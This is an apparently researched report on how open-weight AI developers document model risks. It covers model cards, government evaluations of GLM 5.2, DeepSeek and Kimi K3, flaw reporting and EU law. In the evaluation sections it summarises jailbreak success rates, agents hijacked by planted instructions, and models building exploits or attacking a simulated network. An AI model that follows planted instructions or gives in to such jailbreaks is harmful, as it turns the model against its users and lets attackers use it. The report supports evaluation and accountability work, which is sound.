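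Not knowing how to test for a risk leads fairly directly to generic warnings. The academic developer said that his team needed to know what sort of facts their model invented and how often. They had only tried the model informally, so they could write only that such models tend to invent facts and that readers shouldn't rely on them. "People building the models, they are not necessarily trained for this task," he said. At the company behind the image-and-text model, an ethics team tried to provoke offensive output and helped write the section on bias and risks, the only section that the developers hadn't written themselves.

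The developers also disagreed about who should report risks. One saw no need to report gender bias because his training data was public, and he supposed that somebody else might be testing for it. Another said his team pasted the same disclaimer into every card so that people would know "we just provide the files". Some of this is reasonable, since the maker of a general model can't test every use. But someone who fine-tunes a model can't rely on the original developer's tests. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parents to produce toxic content. If one of those models copied its parent's toxicity score, its risk statement would be specific but badly wrong.

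Tang and colleagues argue that these uncertainties set generative AI apart from earlier machine learning, where developers generally knew what to document but lacked time or support. The uncertainties can't be the whole explanation, because risk statements were already poor before ChatGPT. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the documented information was often vague and that only 35% of models' documentation discussed bias or ethics. The most popular Hugging Face models were no better documented than the others.

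Some interviewees also knew roughly what they could report and chose not to. A developer at a startup thought benchmarks for bias and invented facts existed, but said the company was putting efficiency first. Another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". The interviewees had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do. They are unlikely to include people who leave the template untouched, so the interviews explain generic statements better than blank ones.

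### What developers gain by writing more

Reuel and colleagues heard more about incentives from the ten people they interviewed in autumn 2025, five of whom worked for companies. One of the five said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that "we downplay" bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. An academic said that corporate customers worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation, and think bias is less likely to do so.

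Reuel and colleagues scored release reports, and their results mostly fit this account, since sensitive content got the most coverage. Difficulty alone also doesn't easily explain why reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after 2022, because developers had reported it before.

But the researchers interviewed only a small group, found through their own contacts and those contacts' contacts. The interview guide also called for showing charts of the reporting trends before asking what had caused them, and most people can think of a reason for a decline they have just seen.

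Users don't seem to press developers for better risk statements. In the Hugging Face discussions that *When Models Meet Users* sorted by topic, fine-tuning came up 49 times and bias or fairness only twice. Hugging Face's own user study suggests that people may read warnings without posting about them, but a developer who judges demand by the discussion page wouldn't see those readers.

The best evidence on rewards is the experiment in which Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models and saw downloads rise in one batch but not in the other. They chose from the 5,000 most-downloaded models, taking ones from 2021 or 2022 with no card or a card of at most 100 words. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone. The estimated effect is

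(change for models given a card) − (change for models left alone)

with each model's downloads divided by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models don't dominate. In the batch where downloads rose, the 95% interval for the 29% increase is wide, from 10.6% to 47.5%.

The researchers decided which models got a card, so the rise can't simply reflect better developers writing better cards. This makes the experiment stronger evidence about cause than a survey. But it tested whole cards, so it doesn't show whether users reward the risk section itself. A fairly easy way to test that would be to add only a risk section to half of a set of otherwise complete cards.

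The study by Chakraborti and colleagues was observational, so it provides weaker evidence about cause. Models with reported evaluations were more likely to have documented risks, which may well be because testing reveals problems that developers then write down. But the odds of having risk documentation were almost nine times as high for models whose developers reported carbon emissions, and measuring emissions can't reveal a bias. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that some developers fill in the whole card and others don't. Larger teams were also more likely to document risks, and people who had uploaded many models were less likely to, as one would expect if developers are short of time.

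Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competing on performance can make developers less accountable, which would explain why the more accurate leaderboard models documented risks less often. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, and the analysis estimated the effects of 24 characteristics at once. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that submitting many entries may indicate competitiveness. Yet models with more submissions were, if anything, slightly more likely to document risks, though that could be chance.

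### The case for saying less

Some developers have good reasons to write little, including the time and expertise that risk statements require. Liang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes per model card, but their writer was a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, and the time doesn't include new safety tests. Hugging Face's guidance divides the work among developers, social scientists and managers, but individuals upload most models. Reuel and colleagues warn that stricter reporting requirements could burden small developers and organisations in the Global South most.

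Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that platforms could set clearer priorities and offer easier testing tools. Chae and colleagues would ask more of developers whose models are more capable or risky. Testing would still cost money under either proposal, but a developer who can't afford a test can write "we did not test this".

Legal exposure is another reason. Tang and colleagues interviewed a developer who had copyrighted material in his training data and feared legal trouble if he distributed it. Developers in that position often disclose a dataset's size but withhold details that might reveal a violation. Other developers worried that describing appropriate uses would make them responsible for inappropriate ones.

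Reuel and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are rules that protect developers who report problems in good faith. The need for such rules partly supports the objection, since without them a cautious lawyer has some reason to prefer a generic disclaimer. Safe harbours might also do little for a developer whose real worry is unlicensed data. Chae and colleagues add that developers who disclose too little voluntarily may end up with stricter regulation, but that risk falls on the whole industry, and one developer's silence hardly changes it.

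A detailed account of a model's weaknesses can also help someone exploit them, and an open-weight developer can't fix the copies that people already have. Developers could share the sensitive details only with an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest. This concern applies to only a small share of risk statements, since few of the risks in Rao and colleagues' catalogue involve malicious use. A warning that a model invents court cases, for example, wouldn't help an attacker.

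The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest objection in 2011, when they argued that mandated disclosure often fails the people it is meant to help. As Chae and colleagues summarise the argument, documents such as privacy notices and nutrition labels often don't inform their readers. They are also burdensome to produce, crowd out more useful information, reduce competition, and widen the gap between more and less educated people.

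Chae and colleagues reply that model card readers are technically skilled and can use disclosure better than ordinary consumers. Tang and colleagues' interviews cast some doubt on this. One interviewee, an active Hugging Face contributor, complained about having to read "a very long page" and preferred to experiment with the model. Chae and colleagues accept part of the criticism and recommend keeping the template short enough that people notice what matters.

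Requiring more disclosure could also produce more boilerplate. Reuel and colleagues worry that publicising the gaps will encourage superficial compliance. A developer who already pastes one disclaimer into every model card could easily satisfy a rule against empty risk sections. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform, but someone would have to pay for those, and the same disclaimer would pass a check that looked only for text under the heading.

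## After release, are risk statements tested or updated?

Government agencies, companies and academics test prominent open-weight models after release, but developers have seldom made risk statements that the test results could confirm or contradict. There is less evidence on whether developers update their risk statements. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI rewrote a model card after a participant in a hacking contest exposed a gap in it, but no study seems to have counted how often other developers do the same.

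### GLM 5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates Chinese models and publishes the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is unusually helpful because it prints Z.AI's claims about the model, released on 16 June 2026, next to the agency's own results. (Hijacking an AI agent means planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it works for the attacker.)

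| Subject | Z.AI's statement | CAISI's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, against open models | the strongest on standard benchmarks | probably the strongest at release | agree |
| Coding, against closed models | "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" | well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test | conflict |
| Ability to attack software | no results | probably the highest of any open-weight model at release | nothing to compare |
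| Resistance to hijacking | no results | no successful hijack with publicly available attacks | nothing to compare |
| Refusals | no results | refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 attack-building tasks | nothing to compare |

Z.AI gave no results on the three subjects most relevant to risk. A downloader could have guessed from GLM 5.2's skill at writing code that it would also be good at attacking code, but would have had to wait for CAISI's results to know how good. Some of the missing results would have reflected well on Z.AI, since GLM 5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested.

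GLM 5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of the 10 longer tasks, which asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack but had no such obvious purpose. The statement "Refuses malicious cyber requests" would therefore have been roughly true, but it could have misled readers about the longer tasks. Thirty requests is also a small sample. Even if a model refused all 30, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate would extend down to about 89%.

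The conflict over coding is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Z.AI based its claim on standard benchmarks, while CAISI's main evidence against it is PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. GLM 5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI has not published PortBench, so developers can't have trained on it, which probably makes it the better guide. But Z.AI can't rerun it to check the result. CAISI's hijacking test and its 30 malicious requests are also private, so readers have to trust CAISI on all three, and the findings are specific but not checkable on the four-level scale. The 10 attack-building tasks come from ExploitBench, a public test, so outsiders could try to repeat them.

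CAISI gives readers some reason to trust its results. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, described its settings, and reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check its setup. It also warned that Z.AI's hosted service might behave differently.

### DeepSeek

Outsiders found a serious weakness in DeepSeek's R1 but had no figure from the developer to compare it with. The Transparency Index gave DeepSeek credit for listing R1's risks but not for reporting test results. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 prompts designed to get around R1's refusals, and all 50 succeeded. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models, including R1-0528, a later version of R1. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference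 models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading US models.

The two tests used different prompts, so they can't show whether R1-0528 was slightly safer than R1, but they show that the weakness was still there several months after the first test. No test result could have contradicted DeepSeek's list of risks. If DeepSeek had written that R1 refused four in five disguised requests, 50 failures out of 50 would have been very hard to reconcile with that claim.

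DeepSeek had published plenty of numbers on V4 Pro's abilities. In its technical report, it rated the model about as capable as US models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. The disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests, since CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, on a set of science questions, and V4 Pro did relatively badly on several tests that DeepSeek's report had left out. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its overall comparison more convincing.

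This matters for risk because some developers, including Thinking Machines and the Apertus team in 2026, justify a release by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to add much danger. A developer making that argument would be tempted to choose the opposite kind of test, one on which its model does badly, and every score it published could still be accurate.

### A test before the weights came out

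Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The agencies told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM 5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. TechInformed points out that the later steps are harder, so reaching step 17 is less than half the work. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 40%. No one was defending the network. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

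UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models, not with anything Moonshot had written about its safety, so this test doesn't confirm or contradict a risk statement either. Four days before the weights were due, Moonshot could still have delayed them, trained the model to refuse more, or put the finding in the model card. Only the last of these does much good once the weights are public. The agencies don't report whether Moonshot did any of them.

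Even government results vary a little. GLM 5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own July assessment and 24% in the joint one. The difference could be due to chance or a change in the setup, so a developer whose published score differs from CAISI's by two or three points hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

### The evaluators' interests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. When it published its 2025 results on DeepSeek, the Commerce Secretary said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The plan's directive partly explains CAISI's choice of subjects. In its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported on the model's abilities, downloads and agreement with Chinese government talking points, but not on whether the model refused dangerous requests.

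There is little sign that the mandate distorted CAISI's results. CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests. Its results on GLM 5.2 also fit those of Thinking Machines, which has different interests. CAISI judged that GLM 5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, and GLM 5.2 scored best of the four Chinese models in the Inkling card.

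CAISI's comparisons favour closed models in one way, because CAISI tested closed models' refusals with the company's filters on and tested open-weight models without added filters. The results fairly reflect what users of each kind of model get, but they can't show which model is better trained.

Competitors and security companies have interests too. Cisco sells security products, so an alarming result could help its business. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, describes running the same 88 safety tasks on the developer's own models and two rivals, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 16,458 graded answers for each model. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a problem with organisations using different judges and allowing different numbers of attempts, which using one procedure for every model avoids. But the developer chose the tasks, and it tested the rival models for comparison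 with its own, not to check their makers' claims.

### Do specific statements get more follow-up?

No study seems to have measured whether specific risk statements are retested or corrected more often than generic ones. The cases suggest that specificity has little effect on whether outsiders test a model. DeepSeek and Z.AI reported almost nothing about safety, but their models got some of the most thorough outside tests of any open-weight developer's, probably because they were popular, capable and Chinese.

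Specificity had more influence on what the tests could settle. CAISI could reproduce individual scores because the developers had published them, and it could dispute Z.AI's comparison with Opus because Z.AI had named the models. On refusals, it could only report a new result. This gives developers a bad incentive to withhold refusal rates, since only a published rate can be proved wrong.

A researcher could test the idea by grading the risk statements of a few hundred models, matching models with similar downloads and release dates, and then counting later retests and revisions. Matching would matter because large companies may both write more and attract more attention.

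### Do developers revise their model cards?

The best-documented revision happened at a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where the Allen Institute for AI invited people to find flaws in OLMo, its open language model. The organisers had written a model card with deliberately ambitious claims, such as that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 for those a panel accepted.

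A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the card could be read as endorsing legal advice. He showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes invented the law, and the panel changed the card to rule out that use. The institute had already ruled it out in another document, which the participants hadn't seen. The flaw was therefore partly a documentation problem, and the correction moved an existing warning to where users would find it.

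The contest also shows that corrections depend on what the risk statement says. The hackers could win by contradicting the card only because it made claims. McGregor and colleagues define a flaw as a departure from what the developer says the model is for. If the developer hasn't said, they argue, "there is no way to show violation of that intent".

Most reports failed the first stage of review, often because they showed one bad answer rather than a pattern. The panel then began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one, and some participants learned to document systematic failures. The institute's staff helped judge the reports and write the paper, so the account comes from an interested party, although they published the changes to the card. Few developers are likely to bring together a dozen experts for two days to debate their documentation.

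Outside such events, researchers have studied changes to models' files more than changes to their warnings. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that the average number of commits (saved changes to a model's folder) rose slightly over time. Later research that *When Models Meet Users* summarises found that as models age, changes to the weights become less common relative to changes to documentation and settings. Developers therefore do revise their documentation, but a commit that fixes a typo counts the same as one that adds a warning, so neither finding shows how often risk statements change.

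Someone could check fairly easily whether risk statements are updated after release, because Hugging Face keeps old versions of each file. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) reports downloading 1,576,166 cards in just under 18 days. At that speed, downloading one version of 5,000 cards would take less than an hour and a half.

The discussion pages on Hugging Face seem to produce few corrections of this kind. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K2.5 listed 47 recent threads. Eighteen offered test results for the page, but none had a title that suggested a safety test. The rest were mostly about bugs and installation, and one user asked for a version of the model with its refusals removed. Nobody had started a thread about the Inkling card's report, a few weeks earlier, that Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% on adversarial prompts. People who find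 a dangerous flaw may well report it privately. Those who post publicly can't count on a reply, since *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) found that most of the people and companies that provide models were absent from the site's forums.

### Where to report a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a downloaded model may not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Four of the 12 belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and accept reports only about that company's AI systems. The other eight, run by security agencies, incident databases and similar groups, accept reports about any model. None of the 12 belongs to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI, though the survey covered only the best-known reporting systems and its consultations were mainly in North America and Europe.

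The reporting forms range from 7 fields to 53, and only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. Most have a field for the model's name but no standard field for the exact version or how the person was using it. Those details are essential for open weights, because users run compressed copies and add their own filters. The OLMo contest had this problem even though the developer was involved. While reviewing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than intended, so some of the flaws came from the connection rather than the model.

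Longpre and colleagues built a shared reporting form called FLARE-AI, which has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once, or download it without sending it. Hugging Face helped develop the system, which could make it useful for models whose makers have no form of their own. The team hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

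### Corrections and copies

When a developer corrects a model card, people who already downloaded the model won't see the new warning unless they return to the page. Other websites may also keep showing an older description. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page, for example, repeats the claim that the model set a new state of the art, along with a note that NVIDIA didn't develop it. A developer can also publish weights with stronger safeguards, but the old ones keep working, and someone who wants the weaker safeguards has no reason to switch.

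Correcting a risk statement can still help responsible users a lot. A company that learns its model invents case law can stop offering legal advice the same day, without new weights. Publishing a way around the model's refusals is riskier because attackers can use it too. It would make sense to publish the kind of failure and how often it occurs, but share the working prompts only with people who can show they need them.

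Makers of derivative models are harder to reach. Uploaders can name the base model in a field on the model card, and Hugging Face could use that field to display a new warning on the page of every model that names the affected one, or to notify the owners. But Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a card. Many of the others may not have needed a warning, but this method would miss any that did. Developers who collect email addresses at download, as the Apertus team does, could also email a warning, although it wouldn't reach anyone who got the files from somebody else.

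FLARE-AI's reports are machine-readable, and when one lists an affected model, the software can add the relevant developers and databases as recipients. In principle, it could eventually add the owners of derivative models too, but Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

Even if the maker of a derivative model receives a warning about the original, they still have to find out whether it applies to their version, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw, left it unchanged or made it worse. They can run the same test on their version if the warning includes the test prompts and the scoring rule. A warning that said only "We have found that this model may give harmful advice" would not include enough detail for them to do this.

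## Do specific disclosures predict fewer incidents?

Nobody knows yet, because no study seems to have matched the release documents of individual models, open or closed, with the incidents those models were later involved in. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. As future work, Chae and colleagues suggest tracking models with more and less complete documentation and comparing how often people misuse them. They warn that it would be hard to establish what caused any difference.

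Specific disclosures could predict fewer incidents for two reasons. Developers who describe a hazard precisely may also be the ones who test for it and fix it. Or the disclosure itself may prevent harm, as when a law firm stops using a model for research after reading that it invents court cases. Either reason would make specific disclosures useful to someone choosing a model. A regulator considering whether to require them needs the second to be true, because making careless developers write precisely wouldn't by itself make their models safer. Warnings also can't do much about deliberate misuse, since a fraudster has no reason to heed them.

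### What developers warn about and what goes wrong

The closest evidence compares risk mentions with incidents in aggregate. Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 risk mentions they extracted from Hugging Face model cards with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. Volunteer editors run the database and group news reports by event, so the 869 incidents cover 4,406 reports. GPT-4o sorted the incidents into the same seven categories as the risk mentions.

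| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI | under 1% | 2% |

The widest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns another 7%. Sorting errors can't explain a gap this large. When the team had GPT-4o sort 967 risks from academic work that people had already sorted, it chose the same category for 83% and wrongly assigned only 32 to malicious use. Malicious use wasn't especially hard to foresee either, since it accounted for 17% of those academic risks.

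The table shows which subjects developers neglect as a group, but not whether a given card predicts what happens to its model. Suppose 100 models carry one warning each, four of the warnings concern malicious use, and 22 of the models' 100 incidents involve malicious use. The percentages would be 4% and 22% whether all 22 incidents involved the four models with that warning or all involved the other 96. In the first case the warnings would be excellent predictions, and in the second they might even have prevented some incidents.

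The two columns also cover different things. The incidents in the database include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. A Hugging Face card could hardly have covered either. Which failures enter the database also depends on what journalists report, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A deepfake of a politician makes the news, while a model that drops a clause from a contract summary usually doesn't. Developers may therefore be right to write so much about technical failures.

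### From an incident back to a release

A better test of whether specific disclosures predict fewer incidents would have to link each incident to a particular model, but the records seldom allow it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, they found 1,706 (45%) with no named provider or deployer of the AI system, let alone a named model.

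When the records name a company, it tends to be the one whose product failed. The team matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Including companies that supplied a component, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product, added only 53 more. Many model developers don't file with the SEC, so the real number of such cases must be higher, but incident records probably contain little about what runs inside a product.

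Open weights make tracing harder still, because an attacker with a private copy leaves no logs with anyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. A report like that may reflect many victims, but nobody could use it to attribute an attack to a particular model such as Qwen or GLM 5.2. The victim sees only the break-in, and the attacker may have used several models. Even if the police recover the model file, it may be a modified copy of an already modified model.

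Even with perfect records, a plain count of incidents would mislead, because popular models have more chances to go wrong. For example, a model with a specific card might have a million downloads and four incidents, while one with a generic card has 50,000 downloads and one incident. The first would have four times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate (4 per million downloads against 20). Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one download can serve a million people or never be used.

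Careful developers may also find and publish more of their own incidents. Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index includes whether a developer discloses major security incidents and misuse involving its model. A developer that discloses them looks more transparent, but it also has more incidents on record than one that had just as many and didn't report them.

Finally, riskier models, such as those that generate realistic faces, need longer warnings than models that sort support tickets. Companies seem to follow this pattern in their annual reports. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that firms facing greater risk disclose more risk factors and give more space to the type of risk they face. If model developers do the same, a simple comparison could easily find that models with specific warnings have more incidents, even if every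 warning helped.

### The evidence from company filings

The SEC has required companies to describe their main risks in annual reports since 2005, and some did so earlier. Critics call both these risk sections and model cards boilerplate, but researchers have had much longer to compare the risk sections with later events.

The study closest to this question is about computer security. *Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009) compared 62 companies whose security breaches had made the news between 1997 and 2008 with 62 randomly chosen companies that had no reported breach. It used 77 security warnings from the companies' annual reports, 43 from companies with a breach and 34 from the rest. One program grouped the warnings by vocabulary, and another used the groups to predict which companies had later had a breach.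 The predictions were right about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for predicting a breach every time.

Warnings from companies without a breach more often contained words about taking action, such as "implement" and "prevent", while those from breached companies more often used nouns for things that could go wrong, such as "disaster", "loss" and "interruption". If the same pattern held for model cards, a description of a safeguard would be a better sign of fewer incidents than a disclaimer.

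The result is fairly fragile. Wang and colleagues chose the number of vocabulary groups that produced the fewest errors, which makes the method look more accurate than it is, and they held back only 15 warnings at a time for testing. When they added companies that had published no security warning, these also fell into the group with fewer breaches, presumably because companies with little worth stealing saw no reason to warn about breaches.

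An action word also isn't the same as a specific statement. Wang and colleagues reprint a passage from Amazon's annual report for 2000 that includes the admission "We do not have backup systems or a formal disaster recovery plan", which is very specific but discloses a weakness. Anyone grading model cards would need to separate specific weaknesses from specific safeguards, since the two could easily predict opposite outcomes.

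Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that the presence of a cybersecurity warning was related to later reported incidents before the SEC issued guidance in 2011. This was most likely because the companies at risk were the ones that chose to warn. After the guidance, the relationship was no longer significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have led companies to publish warnings whatever their level of risk. If a hosting site made the risk section of model cards compulsory, the presence of a warning would likewise be weaker evidence that a model is risky.

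Allmendinger and colleagues applied this kind of research to AI. For each of the 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report. For half of the incidents, the company had done neither. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. To test whether chance could explain the pattern, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Shuffling would put the share disclosed in advance at 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society, while the actual shares were 62% and 1%. Companies evidently anticipate some kinds of harm much better than others. The study doesn't show whether companies that disclosed a risk went on to have fewer incidents, because it includes only companies that had at least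 one.

Simply comparing companies' incident counts with how specific their disclosures are could be misleading, as Tesla shows. It had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 93% of its incidents, the highest share among the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents. Two AI models graded the passages for a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after. One of the models judged that 46 of the incidents had a passage specific to the kind of system involved, and 26 of those were Tesla's. Tesla warns plainly that people will die in accidents involving its cars. It also has many recorded incidents, surely because cars are dangerous and crashes get reported. By the same grading, only 5 of 27 incidents at Google's parent, Alphabet, had a specific passage, but its search engine is safer than a car however the company words its disclosures.

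The timing of the warnings is another reason for doubt. The team found 972 cases where a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies seem to have reacted more to general news about AI than to their own experience.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity directly. For 14,865 annual reports, they calculated

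specificity = (names of people, places and organisations + percentages, sums of money, times and dates) / total words

The average was about five such items per 100 words. Accounting students who rated 94 of the texts by hand broadly agreed with the scores (a correlation of 0.51). Share prices moved more when a company published a more specific report, but the effect was small. A report one standard deviation more specific went with about 0.08 percentage points of extra movement, compared with an average of 4%. Morgan Stanley analysts also judged the uncertainty in a company's share price better when its report was specific.

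These results suggest that readers use specific statements. Hope and colleagues didn't examine whether the disclosed risks came true less often. They found that companies with more volatile share prices wrote more specifically, while those that spent more on research wrote less specifically, probably to keep secrets from competitors. Both patterns could appear among AI developers, and a study of them would have to account for that.

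The formula wouldn't transfer well to model releases. "On 3 March 2026 our Paris office reviewed the model for safety" has two countable items, the date and the city, in twelve words. That is three times the average rate for annual reports, yet a downloader learns almost nothing from it. "The model often invents court cases when a user asks for precedents" is more useful but scores zero. A person, or a language model whose grading people have checked, would have to grade the statements by their meaning.

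Companies also face different legal pressures from people who release models. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the required warnings may count as "meaningful cautionary language", which protects a company if investors sue over its forecasts. A listed company therefore has a reason to warn of every risk. Because that protection concerns statements to investors, it gives someone uploading a fine-tuned model no similar reason to write a long risk section. A company also remains answerable for its filings year after year, whereas people can repeatedly pass on a model without its card.

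The most encouraging evidence comes from US mines, where research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found fewer injuries after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. They also cite AI companies that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Both disclosures were records of performance, which are closer to a published refusal rate than to a warning. If disclosure can reduce harm from AI models, it will probably do so through published test results.

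### A study that could settle it

A study of models would treat each release as one case, consisting of one version of the weights and everything the developer published with it on release day. Warnings the developer added after something went wrong wouldn't count. Two readers who knew nothing about later incidents would grade each release's statements on about six hazards, from 0 for absent to 3 for checkable. They would also record whether each statement described a weakness or a working safeguard.

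Other members of the team would then search the incident databases for the following two years, sort what they found by the same hazards, and note how firmly each record identified the model. They would list incidents involving derivatives separately. The analysis could use a standard model for counts of rare events:

log(expected incidents) = log(downloads) + *a* + *b* × specificity + developer + type of model + release date

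Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how the incident rate changes with specificity. If *b* is negative, releases with more specific statements have fewer incidents per download. Each step up the scale multiplies the rate by *e* to the power *b*, so a *b* of −0.69 would halve the rate at each step. The developer term restricts the comparison to releases by the same organisation, which matters because documentation varies so much between developers.

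Grading each hazard separately would also allow comparisons within a single release. If a model's card is specific about fraud and vague about bias, researchers could check whether its ratio of fraud incidents to bias incidents is lower than usual. Downloads and the developer's general carefulness are the same for both hazards, so they wouldn't explain a difference. Developers may still write most about the hazard on which their model does worst, and no adjustment would completely remove that problem.

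The larger difficulty is that there may be too few incidents. Suppose a team grades 500 releases, half of them specific and half generic, with equal downloads, and can trace ten incidents to them. If generic releases really have twice the rate, the expected split is about 6.7 incidents against 3.3. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total:

(6.7 − 3.3) / √10 ≈ 1.1

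A difference of about one standard error could easily be due to chance. With ten incidents, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least nine fell in the same half of the releases. If the specific releases truly had half the incident rate of the generic ones, a split that uneven would occur about one time in ten. About one time in five, the specific releases would have at least as many incidents as the generic ones, which could be misreported as evidence that warnings don't work.

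The team would need about 70 traceable incidents for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference. At the same hypothetical rate, that means 3,500 releases. Incidents would probably cluster, which would raise that number, because ten incidents involving one popular image generator are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Adjusting for the developer would raise it further.

With Wang and colleagues' design, a team could start from the models with known incidents and pick a few similar models without any, so it wouldn't have to grade thousands of cards. It would still have the same number of incidents to study.

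Two other approaches wouldn't need as many incidents. In the first, researchers could run the same safety tests on all 500 models and see whether those with specific risk statements do better. This would give a result for every model and wouldn't depend on which incidents journalists noticed. It would show whether developers who write specific statements make safer models, but not whether people come to less harm.

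Chae and colleagues also suggest controlled experiments on engineers who build on downloaded models. Researchers could give half the engineers a card with a generic warning that the model "may produce inaccurate information", and the other half a card with a specific warning that it invents court cases, including how often. They would then count how many in each half add a step that checks citations. If 60% did so with the specific card and 30% with the generic one, about 40 engineers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

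## Which open-weight developers must disclose risks by law?

Most open-weight developers are not legally required to write about their models' risks, or at most must briefly describe the models' limitations. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover open-weight models, but the most demanding requirements apply only to developers of the largest ones. Even those developers can send much of what they write to a regulator without publishing it.

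### The EU's four duties

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data takes about that much computing, so the definition covers most well-known open language models.

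The current law, which the Commission reproduces in European Commission's *Article 53*, gives the developers of these models four duties:

| What the developer must produce | Who receives it | Do open-source releases need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | no |
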